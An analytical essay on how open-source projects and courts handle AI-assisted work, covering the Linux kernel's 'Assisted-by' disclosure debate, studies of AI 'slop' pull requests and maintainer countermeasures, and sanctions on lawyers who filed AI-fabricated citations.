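In 2025 Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), mentioned in a talk that he had generated a patch, or proposed change, with an LLM. According to LWN, this surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch. The kernel later adopted a rule that contributors who use AI should add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version.

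By July 2026 some kernel developers wanted to weaken or drop the disclosure rule. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, objected that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and proposed replacing the product names with "LLM". He would have preferred to end disclosure altogether, because most people outside the core group ignored the rule. Layton proposed deleting the rule, arguing that the data were unreliable and that nobody had a clear purpose for them.

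Corbet (2026), in a reply to Brauner, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, the names would help developers find code it might have tainted, and if a model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw, they would know where to look. He could not guess whether either use would matter. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in the thread on Layton's proposal, had a more immediate use for the tag, because he reviews AI-assisted patches differently. He did not care what the tag said as long as it identified those patches.

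The developers settled on something close to Brauner's compromise. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide now specifies "Assisted-by: LLM", with no product name. This keeps the signal that Kroah-Hartman wanted but gives up the ability to trace a model's code later. Only humans may add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify the right to submit the code. Under the guide's procedure for bugs found by AI, the assistant must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, and state what it could not test. A human must review the result, and the assistant may never send anything itself.

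A tag that helps reviewers may also put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, said in the same discussion that he uses the information to prioritize patches. He did not say whether he gives AI-assisted patches higher or lower priority, but contributors who suspect it is lower have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Yang and colleagues note the same worry about differential treatment and say that many projects respond by assuring contributors that they are not policing tool use.

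Deno, another program for running JavaScript, promises not to penalise contributors for using AI, but will reject a pull request if maintainers suspect undisclosed use. This gives contributors a reason to disclose their AI use, provided that maintainers can recognise it when it is hidden. Maintainers could also falsely accuse someone who used no AI but happens to write like a chatbot.

Another message in the kernel discussion proposed instead teaching Sashiko, a tool that reviews kernel patches, to flag AI-written ones. The sender thought careless AI patches were easy to spot from their useless comments and needless rewriting. If so, a detector would find the patches that most need attention, but it would probably miss a subtle mistake in a patch somebody had tidied up.

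Another limit of disclosure, also apparent in Deloitte's corrected report, is that readers can learn that an AI helped without learning what anyone checked. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another participant in the kernel debate, suggested listing the tasks the LLM had performed, such as design, writing code or writing tests. This seems more useful than naming the model, because a reviewer who learns that the same AI wrote both the code and its tests has good reason to write a test of her own.

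Projects have not agreed on a format for disclosing AI use. Hora and colleagues found that policies which specify a place for disclosure usually choose the pull request description, and less often the commit message, which accompanies each saved change. Some ask for the tool's name and others for the extent of its use. Apache Kafka accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message, but RustPython forbids that line and requires "Assisted-by" with the name of the agent and the model. Some policies require disclosure only when the AI's share is "significant" but don't define the word. The game engine Godot sets a threshold, presuming that changes of under 15 lines are trivial.

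### How the rules change

Hora and colleagues studied how policies develop by searching the 10,000 most popular projects for files devoted entirely to AI policy. They found 92, of which 84 dated from 2026. Maintainers had already revised 51% of them at least once. That proportion will probably rise, since most of the files were months old.

The revised files mostly grew, from a median of 45 lines to 50. Only 31 of the 196 commits that created or changed the 92 files clearly explained their purpose. Eight of these concerned quality controls, seven disclosure and five human accountability. Another five made the policy easier to find, three restricted AI use and three extended the policy to new activities, such as AI-written reviews. One maintainer summarised a change as "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work", which means contributors must provide evidence that a reviewer can inspect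 instead of promising that they have checked.

Most of these changes add requirements, but some projects have relaxed their rules. NetBox, a tool for keeping records of computer networks, replaced its ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for coding agents. Overall, Hora and colleagues see no early sign of a move towards restriction. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study by Hora and Robbes, classed 78% of 118 policies as permissive, compared with 83.3% in the larger study. The difference is weak evidence of a trend, because the later sample included less popular projects and the 36 hand-picked additions. Following the same projects over time would be a better test.

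### Whether contributors follow the rules

A policy records what maintainers want contributors to do. Hora and colleagues leave whether contributors comply to future research, but they cite a 2019 study that compared contribution guides with actual practice and found that most projects departed from their written process. They also cite a study of 385 AI policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found that disclosure of AI use increased after projects adopted a policy. That suggests the policies have some effect, although disclosure could also have increased because more people were using AI.

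Counting disclosures does not show what share of AI use contributors disclose. Corbet found "Assisted-by" tags on 706 commits in a test release of the kernel, about 5% of the total, but nobody in the discussion knew how many commits had involved AI. If contributors had used it for 10% of them, they disclosed half of that use, and if they had used it for 50%, they disclosed only a tenth. Maintainers can also lower the count. Corbet later reported that at least one was stripping the tags from patches before applying them.

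Researchers who study AI use through such traces have the same difficulty. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, examined commits, issues and pull requests in which developers mentioned using ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. They warn that their sample covers only people willing to disclose AI use, who may be the ones who consider it acceptable. It would miss the contributors Cro describes. Some of them told Zig's team that they had not used an LLM, then revealed that they had by passing on its mistakes in their answers to reviewers' follow-up questions.

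The kernel's disclosure rule looks like a written policy without a norm behind it. Corbet thought the project should either find a way to enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

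## How maintainers enforce the rules when submissions outrun reviewers

The kernel's disclosure rule is one of many that are hard to enforce. To enforce a rule that contributors must check their work, a maintainer has to find out whether they did, which often takes longer than it took to submit the work. Many maintainers therefore rely on signs they can spot quickly, such as a vague description or a new account, and risk turning away careful newcomers along with careless ones.

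### Why careless work is hard to identify

A coding agent can supply a tidy description and test results along with the code, so a maintainer may have to do the checking that the contributor skipped. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code. Working through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence for 55.2% to approve a change they believed was mostly AI-written, compared with 28.5% for a human-written change. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one.

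One mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues could once tell from a patch what had confused its author and which design decisions had been difficult, but "now these gaps are smeared by LLM". When reviewers can't see where a newcomer went wrong, they can't easily tell whether the newcomer needs help or never looked at the code.

Some maintainers think AI use is easy to spot. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, a blog post about a widely used compiler, quotes a maintainer of manual pages who looks for fundamental mistakes two lines away from the same thing done perfectly. Even if he is right, many projects allow AI use, and their maintainers still need to know whether anyone checked the result.

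### What happened to merge rates in 2025

Afroz and colleagues began with practitioners' accounts from 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open-source mentors. The most common complaint was the number of submissions, followed by their poor quality and projects closing themselves off in response. People also described contributors who submitted once and vanished, job seekers padding their GitHub profiles, and exhausted mentors. One organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. These accounts are good evidence of what can happen but not of how often it does, since people with a grievance are more likely to post.

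To see whether the complaints matched the data, the researchers collected about two million pull requests and issues from 294 popular projects from 2023 to 2025. They used the first two years to fit a statistical model of each measure's usual level and week-to-week variation, then used the model to predict 2025 as if nothing had changed. The estimated effect is the difference between the prediction and what happened.

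| Difference from prediction, 2025 | All contributors | Repeat contributors | One-time contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | +6.8% | +6.9% | +5.8% |
| Share merged | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |

The 18.18% drop for one-time contributors is relative to the predicted merge rate. The absolute drop is about nine percentage points, which implies that projects merged roughly 41% of these pull requests rather than the predicted 50%.

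One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week, or one per project every twelve weeks. Repeat contributors, who include the projects' own developers, sent nearly all the rest. Kibana, a data visualisation tool, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. Pull requests from one-time contributors may still take up more than their share of reviewers' time, but the study did not measure that.

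The merge rates are also hard to reconcile. Every contributor is either one-time or repeat, yet the overall rate fell less than the rate for either group. This mismatch is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages, though it may arise because the researchers modelled each series separately and gave busier projects more weight.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, so its estimate of AI's effect includes anything else that made 2025 different from the two years before it, such as growth in GitHub itself or changes in who contributes. Ideally the researchers would have compared these projects with similar ones unaffected by AI, but such projects are probably hard to find. They also treated the whole of 2025 as the intervention, although AI tools spread gradually, with no particular change on 1 January.

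Afroz and colleagues tested the model by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. The test correctly showed no effect on pull requests overall, but it showed a false effect on issues, which suggests that issues were already changing before 2025. The paper reports this test only for the combined figures, not for the 18.18% drop. Even if AI did cause the drop, merge rates alone can't show whether newcomers' work became worse or maintainers became stricter with work of the same quality.

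### Ten countermeasures and what they cost newcomers

Afroz and colleagues then interviewed 11 maintainers, listed 11 possible responses, and asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely their projects were to adopt each one. The two most popular, both of which take little effort, were tightening automated tests (73%) and refusing to review submissions with obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites (71%). Checking that contributors understand their work came third, at 67%. Only 39% favoured verifying identities or requiring endorsements, and 34% recruiting more people to sort submissions.

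The policies also tend to rely on measures that take little effort. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against slop in the 281 policies they studied, and sorted them into ten types.

| Countermeasure | Cases | Share of the 188 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request | 91 | 48.4% | rqlite may close apparent slop without comment |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | 20.8% | oxc bans people who repeatedly submit slop |
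| Bar autonomous agents | 26 | 13.8% | Zed accepts nothing from them |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 4.8% | Mypy closes newcomers' mostly AI-written changes |
| Require approval first | 6 | 3.2% | Docusaurus wants significant changes discussed beforehand |
| Give agents instructions | 4 | 2.1% | llama.cpp tells unsupervised agents to stop |
| Label the pull request | 4 | 2.1% | Vitest uses "maybe automated" |
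| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | Kilo Code allows three at a time |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | 1.6% | PocketBase takes them only from existing collaborators |
| Denounce the user | 3 | 1.6% | Ghostty keeps a public list |

The percentages in the table are shares of the countermeasures, not of the policies. About a third of the policies (91 of 281) include a threat to close pull requests. The table counts what projects say they will do, which may differ from what they do.

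When maintainers close an honest newcomer's pull request without comment, the newcomer loses the work and doesn't learn what was wrong with it. Maintainers may not notice how often this happens. Suppose a project receives 70 careless pull requests and 30 careful ones from newcomers, and its maintainers close 90% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones on sight. They are right in 63 of the 69 closures, so their judgment looks good to them even though they have turned away one in five careful newcomers.

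Bans make the consequences of a mistake more serious. oxc's rule applies to repeated slop, so it allows for a bad first attempt. Under the rules of OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, "low-effort or incorrect" submissions made with AI may lead to a ban. A newcomer who used AI and checked the result carefully could still submit incorrect code, as experienced programmers often do.

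A ban on autonomous agents has little effect on a newcomer who submits her own work. However, the Python library Requests permanently bans accounts that behave like bots, for instance by opening pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not". Instructions addressed to agents place no burden on honest people, but they only work if the agent opens the file containing them, which the agents that Yang and colleagues tested seldom did without prompting.

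Rules aimed at newcomers are the hardest for them to get around, because someone can improve a bad patch but can't quickly build a history with the project. PocketBase blames "LLM spam" for its closure to outside patches, which it calls temporary. Outsiders can still open an issue that links to their own modified copy of the code, but they have to hope that somebody follows the link. A requirement for prior approval mostly takes up a newcomer's time, and it may save her from building something the project doesn't want.

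Limits on the number of pull requests seem better targeted, because few beginners need more than three open at once, while someone running an agent across a project might open dozens. Vitest's label also puts little burden on honest people, since the project closes a labelled pull request only if no real person responds within three days. Both measures make mass submission harder without requiring maintainers to judge anyone's understanding.

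Ghostty, a terminal program, goes furthest in punishing people by name. Under its policy, people who submit bad contributions that are clearly AI slop will go on a public denouncement list, which blocks them from contributing again. Other projects may use the list too, so the penalty reaches further than closing a pull request does, and it may deter people who care about their reputation. It is much less effective against someone who can open a new account under another name. Someone listed by mistake could be unwelcome in projects whose maintainers have never seen their work.

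### What maintainers do with pull requests they call slop

In November 2026, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose published *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*. They searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests whose titles or labels contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

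Projects merged 11 of these pull requests, or 0.6%. Half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six and a half hours. A low merge rate is almost inevitable in this sample, since maintainers seldom merge something after labelling it slop. Fast handling was also common before generative AI. A study of pull requests from that period found that projects typically dealt with them in under a day and merged about 85% of them.

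Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed using AI at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Some of the rest may not have used AI. Raskin and colleagues had to rely on the maintainers' judgment, and acknowledge that maintainers may have confused AI output with poor work by beginners. Authors protested in 4.1% of cases, but this doesn't measure how often maintainers were wrong, because an innocent beginner may leave without arguing and someone who submitted unchecked output may argue anyway.

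The researchers also recorded why maintainers flagged or closed each pull request. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, about a quarter, which was more common than any single stated reason. The stated reasons included violating the AI policy (141 cases), changes that made no sense to the maintainer (122), work that simply looked AI-generated (117), insufficient evidence of testing (67), and the author's profile, such as a new account opening several pull requests in a short time (82).

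A contributor can respond to a failed test or a missing screenshot more easily than to "looks AI to me", because a beginner can't prove that she wrote something herself. The profile test has a similar problem, since every newcomer starts with a new account.

Two projects, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, supplied about 42% of the pull requests and 339 of the 439 unexplained cases, so silence was much less common in the other projects. Raskin and colleagues suspect fatigue is behind the silence, but they also suggest some projects may have a policy of not answering or may discuss these cases in private.

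Maintainers used the search terms in only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and most of those had fewer than five flagged pull requests. These counts are lower bounds, because the search misses maintainers who close slop without calling it slop. At least nine in ten of the flagged pull requests date from 2026, which is a problem for the 2025 analysis by Afroz and colleagues because its data end earlier. Either the problem became much worse in 2026 or maintainers started using the word "slop" some time after they first saw such submissions, and probably both.

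### How policies affect the people who contribute

In *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*, Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) studied what happens after projects adopt AI policies. According to Hora and colleagues, the study found that disclosure increased, maintainers engaged more, and review discussions became richer. This is encouraging because it suggests a written policy can give maintainers and contributors something to discuss besides whether AI was involved.

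It is weaker evidence about newcomers. Projects with active maintainers may be more likely to write policies. Someone who reads a policy and decides not to contribute leaves no review discussion for researchers to study, so discussions could become richer while fewer people take part. Longer discussions may also mean more work for the maintainer.

Reviewers' own accounts are more mixed. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) reported more results from what appears to be the same survey of 239 reviewers. About 81% would give special handling to a suspected AI-assisted pull request from a newcomer who might never return, for example by asking for more evidence, but respondents did not favour closing it automatically. Some had also stopped teaching. One no longer wrote long educational comments on work that looked like unmodified AI output, and now asked newcomers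 to show that they understood the change first.

The survey also partly supports the worry that disclosing AI use puts honest contributors at a disadvantage. A commenter in the GCC debate put the worry more strongly: "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers about refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written refactoring without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI-written one. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller, because the AI question always came second and mentioned human explanation.

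### Lost maintainers or an old filter

Afroz and colleagues think that closing pull requests and restricting newcomers saves projects time now but could leave them short of maintainers later, since maintainers start as newcomers. That takes years, so a project could look healthy long after it stopped bringing new people in. These measures may also shut out people whose rough first attempts projects used to welcome.

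The opposing view is that open source always had a filter, because writing a plausible change took effort and some knowledge of the project. On this view, a maintainer who demands evidence of effort is only restoring the filter that AI removed. Projects may also lose little work by demanding it. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which casual contributors were about 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the commits.

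We can't learn much about future maintainers from that figure, though, because it covers people who stayed casual contributors. The worry is about the few who would have become regulars, and nobody can tell the two groups apart at their first pull request.

Keeping every submission open also hurts newcomers. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, says in *Sustaining open source in the age of generative AI* (2026) that low-effort AI contributions "quietly tax every thoughtful contributor waiting in the queue". Cro similarly defended Zig's ban as a way to save the team's attention for newcomers likely to stay. Refusing some work quickly may give maintainers more time to teach.

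The old-filter view is persuasive for only some countermeasures. Asking a contributor to explain her change tests roughly what the effort of contributing used to test, and she can pass by learning the code. Accepting work only from existing collaborators tests whether the maintainers already know her, which she can't change by improving the patch. Closing pull requests on sight falls somewhere between these, depending on how well the maintainer judges them.

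Nobody has yet shown that these measures reduce the supply of maintainers. The 18.18% drop concerns whether projects merged people's work, and doesn't show who would have stayed. Research from before coding agents, cited by Rahman and colleagues, gives some reason for concern. About 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests were not accepted said it had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. A better test would compare projects that restricted newcomers with similar ones that didn't, and count how many first-time contributors were still active two or three years later. It is too early to run that test because most dedicated AI policies date from 2026.

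For now, asking for an explanation seems better than turning submissions away, because it does less damage if the worry about future maintainers turns out to be right. It takes up maintainers' time, though, and may not work for long. Afroz and colleagues suggest questions that are easy for someone who has worked on the project and burdensome for someone submitting in bulk, but they don't know how quickly agents will learn to answer them.

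## How courts punish unchecked filings, and whether penalties deter

A judge can order a lawyer to say where a citation came from, and can fine the lawyer, remove them from the case or report them to the body that licenses them. Because the judge knows who the lawyer is, the lawyer can't simply disappear, as a newcomer can when a maintainer asks them to explain a suspicious patch. If penalties can make people check AI output anywhere, they should do so in court. Yet judges have found invented or misdescribed authorities in hundreds of lawyers' filings since *Mata*, and it is still hard to tell whether the penalties are working.

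### The duty that comes with a signature

In US federal trial courts, the duty to make a reasonable inquiry comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a filing, a lawyer also certifies that her legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata*, Judge Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

Rodriguez describes how the rule reached this form. Under the first version, from 1938, judges looked for bad faith, and for about forty years they rarely punished anyone. A 1983 amendment required judges to consider instead whether the lawyer had behaved reasonably, and to sanction every violation. Critics complained that this was too harsh and discouraged lawyers from trying new legal theories. Since 1993 judges have been free to impose no sanction, and any they do impose must be limited to what is enough to deter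 the lawyer and others in a similar position. Because the rule makes deterrence the purpose of these penalties, it is fair to judge them by whether they deter.

The 1993 amendment also created a "safe harbour". A party seeking sanctions must first warn the opponent, who then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing and avoid punishment. This grace period doesn't apply when a judge spots the problem and orders the lawyer to explain it, which is how most AI cases begin.

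Federal appeals courts disagree about what the judge must find in those cases. Most ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the paper. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits look for conduct close to contempt of court, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, also requires bad faith. The bad-faith requirement is one reason the lawyers' evasions mattered so much in *Mata*, and it explains why another New York judge imposed no sanction for invented cases in *United States v. Cohen* (2024).

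Appeals courts can discipline a lawyer under their own rules for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". The Fifth Circuit dropped a proposed AI certificate that many of the 13 public comments had called unnecessary. Two years later, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She wrote that the existing rules were "well equipped to handle these types of cases".

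In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit explained why AI needs no special treatment. A lawyer who signs and files a false citation breaks the rules, and it generally doesn't matter whether he got it from a chatbot or made the mistake himself. The court warned lawyers to read everything they cite, so confirming that each case exists is not enough.

### How the penalties grew

The $5,000 fine Castel imposed in *Mata* now looks small beside the heaviest penalties. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of 19 US matters from the legal software company Vaquill AI, includes five that show the rise in penalties.

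| Order | What was wrong | How the lawyers responded | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Five bad citations | Admitted using ChatGPT | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, September 2025 | 21 of 23 case quotations in the opening brief fabricated | Admitted not reading the final briefs | $10,000 |
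| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, fees set March 2026 | 15 invented cases, plus fabricated quotations | Deleted the fakes but kept the arguments | $110,204.38, and the claims dismissed |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Sixth Circuit, March 2026 | Over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact | Refused to answer the court's questions | $15,000 each, plus the other side's fees and double costs |
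| *LNU v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Invented cases, false quotations, misdescribed cases | Denied using AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |

The Alabama judge removed three lawyers from the case instead of fining them because, she wrote, reprimands and modest fines had not been enough to deter lawyers. In *Noland*, a California case, the lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors, and filed them without reading them. The court responded that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". Six months later the Sixth Circuit quoted that sentence in *Whiting*, although it never established whether the lawyers in that case had used AI.

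In *Couvrette*, the court charged $500 for each of the 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight fabricated quotations, for a penalty of $15,500. It then added $94,704.38 for the other side's legal fees, which made up 86% of the total. Oregon's state appeals court seems to use the same rates. In *Doiban*, decided the same month, it counted at least 15 invented cases and nine fabricated quotations and arrived at a minimum of $16,500, which it reduced to $10,000. Charging twice as much for a quotation makes some sense, because a quick search for the case name won't reveal that a quotation from a real case is false.

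These are the most severe orders, and most penalties are much milder. Rodriguez found that fines under Rule 11 ranged from $250 to $7,500, and that fee awards reached $85,567.75 in one case. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. Of 50 decisions he lists from 9 to 23 January 2026, 21 ended in a warning and only five in an order to pay money. Two of the 22 decisions involving lawyers included such an order, but some of the 22 were orders to explain the errors, so penalties may have followed.

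Some lawyers have also been suspended, usually for other misconduct as well as the fake citations. In November 2026 Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). When a federal judge asked her for copies of the cases, she sent 1,395 pages that did not include them. She had also neglected other clients, one of whom won $625,000 from her for malpractice. In California, one lawyer agreed to a 30-day suspension for a motion with nonexistent citations, according to the Daily Journal.

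English judges have relied more on warnings and referrals. In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court said that lawyers who cite fake cases could face referral to their regulator, contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. A senior crown prosecutor nevertheless cited an invented case to the same court in 2026. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the case apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, and that two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

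### What candour is worth

The suspension in *LNU* had more to do with what the lawyers did after filing than with the filing itself. Their opening brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". One of the lawyers noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing. They told the court that the names were typographical errors and asked to substitute *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, real cases that do not support the brief's points. At the hearing, one of the lawyers repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. The judges wrote that an early admission and apology might have earned a lesser sanction, and attributed the severity to a "repeated failure of candor".

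The lawyer in *Fletcher* blamed her false quotations on free legal websites. The court searched the case summaries on three of those sites and found none of the quotations. The search shows why judges resent false explanations, since someone has to check those too. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility.

Apologising doesn't help much if the lawyer keeps filing fake citations. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer filed 23 of them, many after learning of the problem. He pointed out that 90% of his citations were accurate, but this did not persuade the court, which fined him $5,000 for the fakes.

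Courts may still severely punish lawyers who admit what they did. On the day the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* issued her second order to explain, the lawyers admitted in writing that they had used ChatGPT, and she still removed them from the case. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit credited a court-appointed lawyer with responding promptly and candidly, but it refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him and referred him for possible discipline.

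It is unclear how much candour reduces a penalty. The evasive lawyer in *Fletcher* paid $2,500, less than the $3,000 that a Wyoming judge imposed on an honest one in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025). But the cases involved different judges and different errors, so comparing the fines doesn't show how much candour helps. There is better evidence from two appeals courts, where judges said that honesty would probably, or at least possibly, have reduced the penalty in the case before them.

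The reward matters because a lawyer who finds a fake in her own brief after filing it must decide whether to confess. Suppose she would pay $1,000 if she confessed and $15,000 if she kept quiet and somebody found out. On money alone, silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below one in fifteen. Courts can encourage her to confess by punishing concealment more or confession less. A severe penalty for everyone, including those who confess at once, could encourage her to keep quiet.

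### Who else has to check

Judges increasingly punish lawyers who put their names to someone else's filing without checking it. The two lawyers in *Wadsworth* who signed a colleague's motions without reviewing them paid $1,000 each. The judge in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), a Mississippi case, went further. She barred out-of-state lawyers on both sides from appearing in the district for two years because they had cited invented cases. She also fined the local lawyers who had sponsored them $1,000 each and disqualified them from the case for failing to review the filings, which they had not written.

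A local lawyer may get better treatment by accepting the blame. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Supervisors have also had to answer for their staff's work. In *LNU*, law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's legal arguments. A written policy banned AI and required the graduates to check their citations, but nobody enforced it, and the lawyers who reviewed the briefs did not normally look at the citations. After the court intervened, the firm hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief. In *Farris*, the court-appointed lawyer had left the checking to "staff", and the Sixth Circuit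 found that this fell short of his obligations.

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for fakes, but they do not always find them. The government's lawyers in *LNU* did not flag the invented cases in their reply, and the Ninth Circuit judges noted this but punished no one for it. In *Noland*, the court declined to make the offending lawyer pay opposing counsel anything, because they had not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them. By contrast, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Opponents can recover fees by finding fakes and may lose that chance by missing them, though this falls short of a duty to catch them.

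Judges have made the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticized two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. In letters that Grassley released in October 2025, both judges said that a staff member had used AI on a draft that was issued before the usual review. This is close to what happened at the firm in *LNU*, but Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, so nobody could fine the judges under it. They withdrew the rulings and tightened their procedures.

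### When skipping the check pays

A simple economic model shows when penalties would change a lawyer's behaviour. Checking a brief costs *c*, and an unchecked brief has a chance *p* of leading to a penalty of size *S*. A lawyer who cares only about money skips the check when *c* is greater than *p* × *S*. Checking and not checking cost the same on average when *p* = *c*/*S*.

Suppose checking a brief takes a lawyer three hours, which she values at $200 each, or $600 in total. If the fine is $3,000, skipping the check saves her money on average when the chance of a penalty is below 20%. That break-even chance falls to about 4% for the $15,500 penalty in *Couvrette* and about 0.5% for the full $110,204.

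The chance of a penalty may well be small, because several things have to happen first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in five unchecked briefs contains a fake, somebody notices half of the fakes, and judges fine one in five of the lawyers caught. The chance of a fine is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. A $3,000 fine would cost this lawyer an average of $60 per unchecked brief, and a $15,500 fine would cost her $310. The fine would have to exceed $30,000 for checking to be cheaper.

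Doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect in this model as doubling its size. In a 2013 review of research on crime, however, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more reliably than the severity of the punishment. That finding may not transfer to lawyers, but it gives some reason to doubt that a few six-figure orders will deter them much if most fakes go unnoticed or end in a warning.

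The model leaves out several reasons to check. A lawyer who files a bad brief may lose the case and the client, and a suspension could cost her far more than a fine. Many lawyers would also read the cases they cite even without a penalty. But a fine deters less if lawyers don't have to pay it promptly. The Cleveland lawyer had agreed to pay her $7,500 federal penalty at $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

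The model also assumes that the lawyer knows the risk. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found that in many cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. A lawyer who thinks these tools can't produce fakes will skip the check whatever the fine. A sanction against another lawyer can help only by alerting her to the risk. Elrod thinks ignorance stopped being an excuse some time ago, which may be right as a matter of law but doesn't make lawyers better informed.

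In Bicchieri's terms, each published order strengthens the expectation that lawyers ought to check, since a judge has insisted on it. But a lawyer who reads about hundreds of such cases may also conclude that many of her colleagues don't check. That would weaken the norm, which also depends on the belief that other lawyers do check.

Pfefferkorn's study suggests that checking is most burdensome for lawyers who work alone or in small firms. She examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. These figures don't show that small firms are more careless, because most American law firms are small and she counted firms rather than lawyers. Large firms may also catch more errors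 before filing. But lawyers working alone have no junior colleague to look up citations, so they have to use their own time.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days. Some of those filings may have been made before the first penalty, so the repeats may not show that penalties failed to deter. *Coomer v. Lindell* is a clearer example of failed deterrence. The lead lawyer and his firm paid $3,000 in 2025 for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations, and in 2026 the same judge fined them another $5,000 for citing a trial court's decision as if an appeals court had made it. The judge doubted that this was only human error.

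### Rising and falling counts

Rodriguez argues that Rule 11 is failing to deter lawyers, pointing mainly to the cases that kept accumulating after *Mata*. Several judges agree: one Indiana court wrote in 2025 that past sanctions "have evidently failed to act as a deterrent", and Elrod called the problem "getting worse—not better". The figures available to them supported that impression. By Vaquill AI's count of Charlotin's data, US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, with another 361 in 2026 by early October.

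A rising count can't show that penalties failed, because it depends on how many briefs lawyers write with AI, what share of those contain a fake, and how many of the fakes end up in the database. If lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% contain a fake, and the database picks up 10% of those, it will list 200 cases. If they file 400,000 the next year, 1% contain a fake, and the database picks up 15% of those, it will list 600. The count will have tripled even though each brief was half as likely to contain a fake.

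Use and detection probably both rose. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private US firms were using generative AI for at least one purpose. Charlotin started his database in April 2025 and gathers cases through referrals, searches and automated extraction, so a decision from 2026 is more likely to reach him than one from 2023. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for.

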